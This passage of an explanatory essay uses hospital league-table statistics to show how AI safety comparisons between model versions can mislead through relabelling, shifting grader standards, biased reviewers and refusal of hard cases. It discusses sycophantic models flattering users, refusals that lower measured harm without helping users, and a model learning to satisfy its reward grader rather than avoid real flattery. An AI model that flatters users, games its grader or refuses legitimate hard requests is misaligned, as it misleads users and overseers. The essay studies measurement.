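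When Feinstein and colleagues sorted patients by their symptoms, which the scans couldn't change, survival in the two periods was similar. Moving patients between stages doesn't explain why overall survival was also higher in 1977. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* points to a "zero-time shift", in which the later patients were in better condition when researchers started counting their survival time. A similar shift could occur if a developer counted harms in the ten turns after a classifier first detected distress. A new classifier that detected distress earlier would start the count at a calmer point in the conversation.

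The main effect is easy to reproduce with conversations. Suppose a new classifier moves 10,000 borderline conversations, containing 8 harms, from "ordinary" to "sensitive". The conversations and the replies are the same as before:

| | Old labels: conversations | Old labels: harms | Old rate per 100,000 | New labels: conversations | New labels: harms | New rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
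| Ordinary | 90,000 | 18 | 20 | 80,000 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Sensitive | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 20,000 | 28 | 140 |
| All | 100,000 | 38 | 38 | 100,000 | 38 | 38 |

The harm rate falls by 38% in ordinary conversations and by 30% in sensitive ones, although only the labels have changed. Under Kitagawa's formula, better answers would appear to have removed 15.4 harms per 100,000 and riskier use to have added 15.4. The new labels may well be more accurate, as the new cancer stages were, and a developer has good reason to use them from then on. But it can't compare rates under the new labels with rates under the old ones.

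### One label, different risks

Even if everyone applies the same labelling rule, the resulting groups may differ. In 2007 Jon Nicholl, who later helped develop the method of sorting patients into risk bands, described the *constant risk fallacy*, the assumption that a risk factor carries the same risk in every hospital. When the risk differs between hospitals, adjusting for the factor can increase the bias instead of removing it.

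*Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as having had a stroke and the other as having fainted (syncope). Suppose two hospitals give identical care and 20% of stroke patients die at each, while the national death rates are 20% for stroke and 1% for fainting. If one hospital records 10 of its 100 stroke patients as having fainted, its expected deaths fall from 20 to 18.1, but 20 patients still die. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths is then 1.10, while the other hospital's is 1.00, even though their unadjusted death rates are the same.

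In 2009, Mohammed and colleagues found signs of this problem in England's hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* reports that, in their study, the effects of two risk factors, other illnesses and type of admission, varied considerably between hospitals. Differences in coding and admission practices could explain this variation. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* notes that in some data a greater burden of other illnesses even appeared to protect patients.

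In the ratio's favour, the same paper reports that leaving other illnesses out of the calculation changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts. A risk factor can also have a weaker effect in one hospital because that hospital gives better treatment to patients with that factor. No one can tell from the data alone whether an effect varies because of the records or the care. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* therefore recommends adjusting for blood test results and vital signs, which depend much less on a coder's judgement.

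Account age could cause this problem for a developer. Suppose that under version 1, a tenth of conversations come from new accounts, many opened by people the developer had banned. New accounts have 100 harms per 100,000 conversations and old ones have 20, for an overall rate of 28. A free trial then starts along with version 2 and brings in ordinary newcomers, whose rate is 20, the same as for old accounts. New accounts grow to half of all conversations.

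If the model hasn't changed, the observed rate is now 24.4. An analyst who assumes that new accounts are as risky as before expects a rate of 60, so the ratio of observed to expected (O/E) is 0.41. The unadjusted comparison overstates version 2's safety by 13%, and the adjusted one overstates it by 59%. The analyst could check whether new accounts carry the same extra risk under both versions. If they don't, the analyst still has to find out whether the people opening new accounts changed or the model improved most at answering them.

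### Different methods, different culprits

In the 1990s the health researcher Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues applied several severity measures to the same patients and found that the choice of measure often changed which hospitals had unusually high or low death rates. In 2010 Shahian and colleagues did the same for hospital-wide death rates, using four commercial methods on Massachusetts data. In 2006, 28 hospitals had higher mortality than expected by one method, but 12 of them had lower mortality than expected by at least one other method.

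*What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates...*, a systematic review of whether such hospitals give worse care, found that only six of the studies it reviewed tried more than one adjustment method. It suggests that the choice of method may partly explain the inconsistent results of research on mortality and quality of care. It also repeats a sardonic remark that shrewd hospitals might try several methods and publish only the most favourable result.

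The four methods used in Massachusetts gave different results partly because they excluded different admissions. When researchers apply two methods to the same patients with the same risk factors, the results can be close, as they were for Nicholl's risk bands and the O/E ratios. So a hospital that looks bad under every reasonable method deserves more concern than one that looks bad under only one.

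A developer has even more choices than a hospital. It can group conversations by topic or by predicted risk, count harms per conversation or per turn, and use either version as the reference. The best response is to run several defensible analyses and publish them all. If version 2 looks safer in one and more dangerous in another, the logs don't show which version is safer.

### Ranks, shrinkage and funnel plots

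Even perfectly adjusted figures are partly the result of chance. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argued in 1996 that league tables of schools and hospitals should show how uncertain each position is. Marshall and Spiegelhalter did this in 1998 for 52 British fertility clinics. They generated many plausible values for each clinic's true success rate, ranked the clinics each time, and recorded the range of positions each clinic took. Because the ranges were wide, they concluded that ranks are extremely unreliable even when clinics really differ.

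Rare harms make the problem worse. Suppose ten deployed models all have a true rate of 48 harms per 100,000 conversations, and the developer checks 100,000 conversations from each. By chance alone, the lowest count would typically be about 37 harms and the highest about 59. A ranking based on these counts would make the last model look about 60% more dangerous than the first.

*Shrinkage* reduces such errors by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving small samples furthest:

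$$\hat\theta_v=w_v\,y_v+(1-w_v)\,\mu,\qquad w_v=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $y_v$ is the observed rate of model $v$, $\mu$ is the average rate, $\tau$ measures how much the true rates differ, and $\sigma_v$ measures how much $y_v$ varies by chance. If all rates are per 100,000, then $\sigma_v^2$ is about $\mu\times100{,}000/n_v$, where $n_v$ is the number of conversations.

Suppose the average rate is 48 harms per 100,000 conversations and $\tau$ is 10. A model with 32 harms in 50,000 conversations has an observed rate of 64. Its $\sigma_v^2$ is 96, so its weight is 0.51 and its shrunken rate is 56. A model with 3,200 harms in 5 million conversations has the same observed rate, but its shrunken rate is 63.8 because, with so much data, its above-average rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

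Shrinkage gives more accurate estimates on average, but it can hide a small hospital that is dangerous. It also assumes that a hospital resembles the others until its own data show otherwise. For a new model version with little traffic, shrinking its estimated rate towards those of earlier versions assumes much of what the developer wants to find out. Manda, Gale and colleagues (2012) compared methods with and without this kind of pooling on deaths within 30 days in *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality*. An analyst can likewise publish the shrunken and raw rates together.

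A *funnel plot* avoids ranks altogether. Each hospital is a dot, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical axis. Two curves show how far a rate could stray from the average by chance, and they draw closer together as the number of cases grows:

$$\mu\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mu\times100{,}000}{n}}$$

With an average of 48, the funnel's limits are about 29 and 67 for a model with 50,000 conversations, and 46 and 50 for one with 5 million. The small model with a rate of 64 is inside the funnel, and the large one is well outside it. At such large volumes, though, differences too small to matter also fall outside the limits. The SHMI, England's official mortality indicator, therefore uses wider limits, which allow for real differences between hospitals that its risk factors don't account for.

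These warnings apply more to exact ranks than to the top and bottom of a table. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quartile. A table can therefore help patients avoid the worst hospitals even if it can't help them choose between the 20th and the 30th.

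### Turning away the hardest cases

Surgeons can also improve their figures by not operating on the patients most likely to die. In a survey Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said public report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for the effect in national Medicare data. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published death rates after bypass surgery, with other states between 1987 and 1994. To gauge how ill patients were, they used spending on their hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily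 turn away, it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states.

Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Report cards led to more bypass operations, but all the extra ones were on healthier patients, whose health didn't measurably improve. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%.

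An analyst who looked only at people who had bypass surgery would have missed this. In that group, the one-year death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point, similar to the benefit that earlier studies had credited to better care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the selection of healthier patients.

Their study covers only the first few years of the report cards, and they warn that later benefits may have been larger. They also found that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may suit those patients better. When they allowed New York and Pennsylvania their own long-term trend, the effects on treatment weakened, but the worse outcomes remained.

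Newer evidence on avoidance is also mixed. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* examined patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood. These patients received mechanical heart support less often and died in hospital more often in states with public reporting. But among those whose shock followed a heart attack, mortality didn't differ significantly.

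A developer can turn away hard cases from all its users. If version 2 refuses to discuss self-harm, or a router sends those conversations to another model, version 2's harm rate will fall whether or not users are any safer. Adjusting for topic can't correct this if the analyst counts only the conversations that version 2 answered.

Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation. A developer could do the same by counting every user who raised a subject, including those who got a refusal or a different model, but it would still not know what happened to people who gave up and left.

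### Did the figures ever save anyone?

New York's death rates did fall, and publication may have had effects other than selection. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* found that the surgeons with the highest mortality were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Hospitals' market shares didn't change in response to their results, so patients don't seem to have driven the improvement by choosing better hospitals.

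Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Cleveland also ran a public reporting programme, but mortality there fell at about the same pace as in the rest of the state, according to a study listed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. In their narrative review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) conclude that reporting has modestly improved some outcomes but may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases.

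Defenders of mortality ratios often cite Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. In 2007 the company Dr Foster published an HSMR of 127 for the trust, meaning 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers suspected a coding problem. A regulator investigated in 2008 and found appalling emergency care, and a public inquiry followed. The managers' explanation was plausible because coding does distort such ratios, and this gave them a convenient reason not to examine care on the wards.

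Lilford and Pronovost argued in 2010 that judging hospitals by mortality rates was "a bad idea that just won't go away". Most people who die in hospital would have died even with the best care, so poor care has little effect on the total number of deaths. A hospital's mortality ratio can therefore make its care look better or worse than it is. Mid Staffordshire was correctly flagged, but that doesn't show how many other hospitals were flagged wrongly. Lilford and Pronovost preferred to measure whether staff follow practices known to help patients.

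*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether trusts with higher mortality ratios had a larger share of avoidable deaths. Trained reviewers read the records of patients who had died at 34 English trusts and judged about 3.6% of the deaths to have been probably avoidable. The trusts' mortality ratios had no statistically significant association with their share of avoidable deaths. A weak association would be expected when so few deaths are avoidable. If 3.6% of deaths at a typical hospital with a ratio of 100 are avoidable, a hospital with twice as many avoidable deaths and otherwise identical patients would have a ratio of only about 104.

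Counting avoidable deaths instead doesn't produce a usable ranking. The British government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year across England. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, judged the plan unsuitable for classifying hospitals, partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable. With about 150 hospitals, reviewers would examine only about 13 deaths at each. At Hogan and colleagues' rate, they would find about one avoidable death for every two hospitals.

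This objection is weaker for AI when the developer counts harmful outputs, because the deployed system produces all of them, whereas most hospital deaths have causes other than poor care. If the developer counts what happens to users, such as suicides among people who had talked to a chatbot, Lilford and Pronovost's argument applies fully. Most of those deaths would have other causes, so even a large improvement in the model might hardly change the total.

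### England tries again

England introduced quarterly league tables for all its NHS trusts in September 2025. The BBC's *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named* reported that specialist hospitals took the top places, led by Moorfields Eye Hospital. Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn, where props hold up some of the ceilings, came last. NHS England published the latest tables on 10 September 2026.

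These tables combine many performance measures, such as waiting times, and are not a risk-adjusted death rate. According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust first goes into one of four segments, and every trust in segment 1 ranks above every trust in segment 2, and so on. Within a segment, trusts with lower average scores rank higher.

A change of segment can move a trust's rank much further than the change in its score does. In NHS England's *Acute trust league table Q1 2025/26*, the specialist Queen Victoria Hospital shared 29th place with a score of 1.70 in segment 3. In the *Acute trust league table* as it stood in June 2026, it was 2nd with 1.58 in segment 1, and two other trusts shared 4th place with 1.70, Queen Victoria's earlier score. Frimley Health also moved from segment 3 to segment 1, rising from joint 45th with 2.2 in the *Acute trust league table Q3 2025/26*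 to 9th with 1.81.

Finances may explain some of these jumps, because a trust in deficit can't rise above segment 3, however good its care. Elkeles and Taylor (2025), in *Flawed league tables risk confusion and harm*, object that this rule penalises good trusts that took on ambitious financial targets to help their region. They also warn of poor data and of pressure to improve appearances without improving care. Elkeles has an interest in the matter because he leads NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, but both writers support league tables in principle.

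Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) criticises the rankings for leaving out many clinical outcomes, including cancer survival. According to a summary by the TRFT Library & Knowledge Service, the Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) lists five problems with how the tables are built and concludes that the method needs to be simpler and more consistent.

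NHS England also warns that a higher rank doesn't mean a trust is better, since trusts treat different kinds of patients. It publishes 95% intervals for the ranks, and one highly placed trust's interval runs from 3rd place to 90th. These intervals reflect how much a trust's scores vary between measures, so they describe uneven performance more than the luck that Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied. Both kinds of uncertainty would affect a single safety score that averaged a model's results on self-harm, cybercrime and bad medical advice.

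*Measuring success* (Foley and Goldstein, 2012), a report on schools and policing, recommends printing prominent "health warnings" on every league table. It also suggests that institutions might avoid some of the tables' side effects by using them only internally. For AI, keeping the figures internal would reduce the temptation to refuse hard cases to improve a published number, but outsiders could not check the developer's claims.

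### When the same case can come back

A developer can give the same opening message to two model versions, whereas two surgeons can't both perform a patient's first bypass operation. The developer therefore doesn't need to estimate what the other version would have done, and most of the objections to adjustment no longer apply. The overall comparison doesn't depend on whether a classifier has labelled the users as distressed, what a new account signifies, or which severity formula the analyst prefers. Labels matter only when the analyst breaks the result down by group or weights it to match real traffic.

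Chance remains a problem, though a smaller one than for hospitals. The developer can draw many answers to the same message, which averages out random variation in the replies but not in the choice of messages. The incentive to avoid hard cases also remains, so the developer has to count unhelpful refusals.

Giving both versions the same cases also measures only the fixed-population effect. To measure the total release effect by comparing live traffic before and after a release, a developer still has to adjust for other changes in its users, and every objection to the hospital figures applies to that adjustment.

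## What if the reviewers changed and the model did not?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a perfect grader. In medical testing, the share of harmful outputs that a grader flags ($c$ in the earlier notation) would be called its *sensitivity*, and the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged ($1-f$) its *specificity*. In these terms, the earlier formula for the observed rate becomes, for a single group of cases,

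$$\text{observed rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true rate})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. It flags 8 of the harmful outputs and about 10 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so the observed rate is about 18 per 100,000. If specificity then falls to 99.98%, the false alarms double and the observed rate rises to about 28, so the harm rate appears to have risen by more than half although the model is the same.

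Sensitivity matters much less here, because a grader that caught every harmful output would add only 2 flags per 100,000 outputs. When harms are rare, almost everything the grader reads is harmless, so a tiny change in how often it flags harmless outputs can affect the total number of flags more than anything else.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models:

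$$\text{estimated true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

This *Rogan–Gladen correction* gives the right answer, 10 per 100,000, when the observed rate is 28 per 100,000 and the specificity is 99.98%. An analyst who still believes the specificity is 99.99% gets 22.5.

The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. That model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%. A safety grader with the same specificity would wrongly flag 3,200 of every 100,000 harmless outputs, and 10 harmful outputs would be hard to distinguish from them.

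Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough when harms are rare. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless outputs to check a grader whose true specificity is 99.99%. On average, the grader flags one of them by mistake. The corrected rate is 10 per 100,000 if it flags one, 22.5 if it flags none (which has a 37% chance), and an impossible −2.5 if it flags two. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 1.6 million harmless outputs to reduce the standard error from this source to 1 per 100,000, and if they read that many, they could count the harms themselves.

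The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

It takes less work to have people check every output that the grader flags. In the example, they would read 18 outputs per 100,000 under the old grader and 28 under the new one. If they reject all the false alarms, they find 8 harmful outputs either way. This count is still too low, because the grader misses 2 of the 10 harmful outputs, but it no longer depends on the grader's specificity. It still depends on the human reviewers applying the same standard each time.

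### Policies, prompts and judge models

A change in the written policy can alter the harm rate without anyone making an error. If a developer decides that stating a drug dose without a warning now counts as harmful, the true rate rises under the new definition. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't adjust for this change, so the developer has to regrade the old outputs under the new policy.

The wording of the grading prompt also affects scores. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked language models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In one sentence of the prompt, the models were told that most submissions are not accepted and asked not to inflate or deflate their scores. Removing that sentence raised the share of papers rated acceptable by 8 to 21 percentage points for each of four models.

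Replacing the judge model had a larger effect. The share of papers rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6 on the same 183 randomly drawn submissions, and 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 submissions. When Guo had each of these four models review about two dozen papers a second time, at most five papers switched between acceptable and unacceptable.

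The newer judge may be more thorough as well as harsher. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had the two Opus versions rate papers from the written criticism alone. The share of papers rated acceptable was 35 percentage points lower with criticism from Opus 5.5 than with criticism from Opus 4.6. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, so most of the extra criticisms seem to have had some basis. A safety grader that improves in this way catches more real harms, which makes the new harm rate more accurate but not comparable with the old one.

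Newer judges aren't always harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and using it instead of its predecessor to pick the top 30% changed 59% of the selection. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem with the scores.

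Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five changes of the model used to mark 977 Brazilian student essays out of 1,000. All five shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points, two upwards and three downwards. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. A school that made the switch between two years would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well in both years.

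These studies concern the quality of papers, proposals and essays. A judge that applies a clear rule about suicide or weapons may well be more stable than the judges in these studies. But in the earlier example, a change in specificity of one hundredth of a percentage point raised the observed harm rate by more than half, so even a much more stable judge could distort the comparison between model versions.

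### Human reviewers and rare harms

Human reviewers can be more consistent than models. On a set of English essays that Sunkavalli also used, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the averages of 11 model judges differed by 15% to 33%. But the two human raters had trained for the same task, so a developer can't expect such close agreement if it hires a new contractor whose staff learned from different examples.

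The same reviewers may also change their standards without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked participants to pick out blue dots among purple ones. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

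If safety reviewers behave the same way, a safer model will make them stricter. As clearly harmful outputs disappear from their queue, they will begin to flag borderline ones, and the improvement will look smaller than it is.

The opposite can also happen. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that much research, mostly on visual search, finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Reviewers who did this would make a safer model look even safer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that feedback after each answer can influence which of the two effects appears. A developer therefore can't assume an effect in either direction, but can test for one by mixing old outputs with agreed labels into the reviewers' queue and checking whether their verdicts on these outputs change. Keeping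 the share of harmful outputs in the queue about constant also removes the cause of the problem.

### Searching harder and finding more

Even when reviewers apply the same standard, they find more harm if they look harder. In hospitals this is known as *surveillance bias*. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied blood clots after surgery, which doctors often find only if they order a scan. Their data covered 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 US hospitals (HealthDay, *Surveillance bias noted in VTE measurement*). The hospitals that scanned most diagnosed 13.5 clots per 1,000 discharges, compared with 5.0 at those that scanned least (MDedge, *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*).

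Bilimoria and colleagues also found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but still had worse clot rates after risk adjustment. Better prevention is unlikely to cause clots, so these hospitals probably found more of them by searching more thoroughly. Some hospitals may still scan more because their patients have more clots.

The effect may be weaker for serious cases. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies of clots in the lungs. Studies in which more patients had scans found more clots overall, but the number of larger clots was not significantly linked to scanning. A developer could report severe harms separately, since a more thorough search probably adds mostly minor ones.

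For an AI developer, searching harder can mean running a classifier on more conversations, adding a button for reporting bad answers, or giving the grader more to read. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) hid the models' written reasoning from the grader in a test on public chat data (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). The grader's estimates of how often models concealed their uncertainty became about three times less accurate. Such estimates could therefore change when a developer starts or stops showing reasoning to the grader, or when a new model writes down less of its reasoning, even if the grader stays the same.

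### Complaints and flagged conversations

Counts of user complaints depend on what users expect as well as on what they get. In spring 2026 many users wrote on X, GitHub and Reddit that Claude had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported in April that a senior director at the chipmaker AMD no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. Anthropic said it had changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, but denied that the change was related to a shortage of computing power or to its new Mythos model. Axios also described a rival explanation, habituation, in which users get used to a model that once seemed magical, expect more of it and notice more flaws.

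Both explanations may be partly right. A lower reasoning setting can make the same model's answers worse, and users whose expectations have risen can complain about answers that are as good as before. We can't tell from the number of complaints how much each contributed. Users who had chosen their own reasoning level would provide a partial check, because Claude Code keeps that setting between sessions. If their complaints rose as much as everyone else's, the new default probably wasn't the main cause, though what they read online might also have influenced them. A more reliable check would be to grade a mixture of answers from before and after the change without showing the grader their dates.

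Complaints create a further problem if a developer reviews only flagged conversations. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson showed that two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients, because either one can put a person in hospital. This effect, called *Berkson's bias*, can also make a model version and harm appear linked among flagged conversations.

Suppose two versions each handle 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. Users flag every harmful conversation, but they also flag harmless ones when replies are slow, 400 times with version 1 and 900 times with version 2. Reviewers then find harm in 100 of 500 flagged conversations for version 1 (20%) and in 100 of 1,000 for version 2 (10%). Version 2 looks twice as safe only because its slower replies led users to flag more harmless conversations.

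Dividing the confirmed harms by all conversations solves the problem in this example, but only because every harmful conversation was flagged. In practice, many are missed, and the share missed may differ between versions. For example, users may be less likely to report mistakes in polite responses. The developer should also review a random sample of unflagged conversations. If it reads one in every 100, each harm found there counts as 100. That makes the estimate noisy when harms are rare, so the sample has to be large.

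### Grading old and new outputs together

The most direct remedy is to grade both versions' outputs at the same time. The developer samples outputs from each version, removes version names and dates, shuffles the outputs and gives them all to one grader whose model, prompt and policy stay fixed. Any drift in the grader's standards during grading then affects both versions about equally.

If the grader makes the same errors on both versions, the comparison correctly identifies the safer version but understates the improvement. Suppose version 2 halves the true rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would flag 18 outputs per 100,000 from version 1 and 14 from version 2, a fall of only 22%, because both counts include 10 false alarms. If people checked the flagged outputs and removed the false alarms, the counts would be 8 and 4, which show the full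 50% reduction.

OpenAI has followed parts of this procedure. In their replay study, Williams and colleagues froze the grading prompts before looking at the real-world results for GPT-5.4 and used the same prompts on both sets of outputs. They also compared several GPT-5 models on a test of difficult prompts. The graders had changed since OpenAI first published GPT-5's results on that test, so they used recomputed rates for that model.

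How much the choice of grader matters depends on whether a developer wants to rank models or measure how often each one behaves badly. Sheahan and Carroll took 10,000 opening prompts and conversations from WildChat and had 15 models from four companies answer them. They then used a GPT-5-series model to grade the answers for misaligned behaviour, without telling it which model had written each one. When they replaced this grader with OpenAI's older o3 model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order.

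This is encouraging, but the rates could still have shifted even though the order was stable. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models because it and those models follow similar policies, and the second judge, also from OpenAI, could have the same bias. Two successive versions of one model are also probably closer in score than most pairs among 15 models from four companies, so their order may change more easily. In Guo's study, two Opus versions ranked 57 papers with a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they rated acceptable differed by 44 percentage points. A developer that publishes a harm rate needs its grader to stay equally strict, as well as to keep the same ranking.

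When the grader has to change, the developer should have the old and new graders mark a shared sample. Sunkavalli tested this on the switch that had lowered essay scores by 133 points. Calibrating each grader on 100 essays with human marks reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the error was within 13 points in 95% of trials. Twenty essays marked by both graders were usually enough to reveal four of the five changes of model, but the smallest change required about 100.

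Rare harms need a much larger sample, because 100 random conversations would almost certainly contain none. But a model grader can grade 100,000 old outputs cheaply. In the opening example, the old grader would flag 18 of them and the new one 28. To find out why the rate rose, people would then need to read only the outputs on which the two graders disagreed.

Zhang and Yang suggest a different fix for each kind of change. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, the analyst can convert the old scores. If it ranks the outputs differently, no conversion will work, and the new judge has to score the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the analyst shouldn't use it.

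A sample with fixed human labels can also reveal unannounced changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes that the current judge keep re-marking such a sample while it grades new outputs. Changes in the product can't affect the old outputs, so if the judge's marks on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. The method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 test runs in which one Gemini model secretly replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt.

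A frozen grader can become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on its hosting platform during Sunkavalli's study. A developer can avoid this by using a grader whose weights it can store. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged grader can agree less with human reviewers as users bring new kinds of cases, so it needs regular checks against human labels.

A frozen grader can also make different errors on two models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, because the grader was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts scores for a grader's error rates, increased the false gap to 33 points when it used the same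 error rates for both models. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. A developer should therefore have people check the grader on each version's outputs separately, particularly if the new version writes in a different style.

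## What do developers' published before-and-after figures show?

Developers publish safety comparisons from real use and from fixed sets of test prompts. In real use, the users and their requests can change along with the model. In the tests, both versions get the same prompts, but developers choose those prompts, often because an older version responded badly to them.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5 and GPT-4o

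A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the system's fast model with the latest version of GPT-4o in early A/B tests, which run two versions side by side on live traffic. In a random sample of replies, the new model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paid users.

Because both models ran at the same time, the season and the news affected them equally. A/B tests normally assign users at random, and if this one did, the two groups were also alike at the start. If both models had the same share of paid users, the overall fall must be between 69% and 75%.

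A simple before-and-after comparison offers no such guarantee, because the share of free users could change at the launch.

Users in an A/B test can still react to the new model. If people who enjoyed flattery wrote less to GPT-5, sycophantic replies would become rarer partly because the model received fewer messages likely to prompt them. This reaction counts toward the total release effect but not the fixed-population effect.

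OpenAI also gave both models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might elicit a bad reply. The sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. Users could not change their messages in response to the model in this test, so the similar result suggests that the model itself caused most of the reduction in real use.

Both results may share a weakness, though. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published figures, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader penalizes, which may not cover everything a person would call flattery.

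The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update of GPT-4o and adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained. GPT-5's improvement would probably have looked larger compared with the withdrawn update.

### Sensitive conversations, measured three ways

OpenAI reported that poor replies on mental health topics were 65% to 80% less common in ChatGPT after the model update of 3 October 2025 than with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. It also published two other comparisons. In one, clinicians rated about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. In the other, an automated grader scored the old and new GPT-5 models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic. The table shows how much less common undesirable replies became.

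| | Real use, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

Many things besides the model could have changed in the real-use comparison, including the hotlines, break reminders and routing. The users may have changed too, for instance because students had gone back to school.

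The real-use rate for psychosis and mania covers only challenging conversations about mental health, so more questions about spreadsheets wouldn't lower it. But it could fall if more people with milder symptoms used the model, or if the classifier began to pick out milder conversations.

The clinicians and the automated grader judged replies to difficult conversations that OpenAI had selected, so changes in users, routing and hotlines have little effect on the comparison. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement makes two models look more alike than they are, so the falls of 39% to 52% may understate the improvement.

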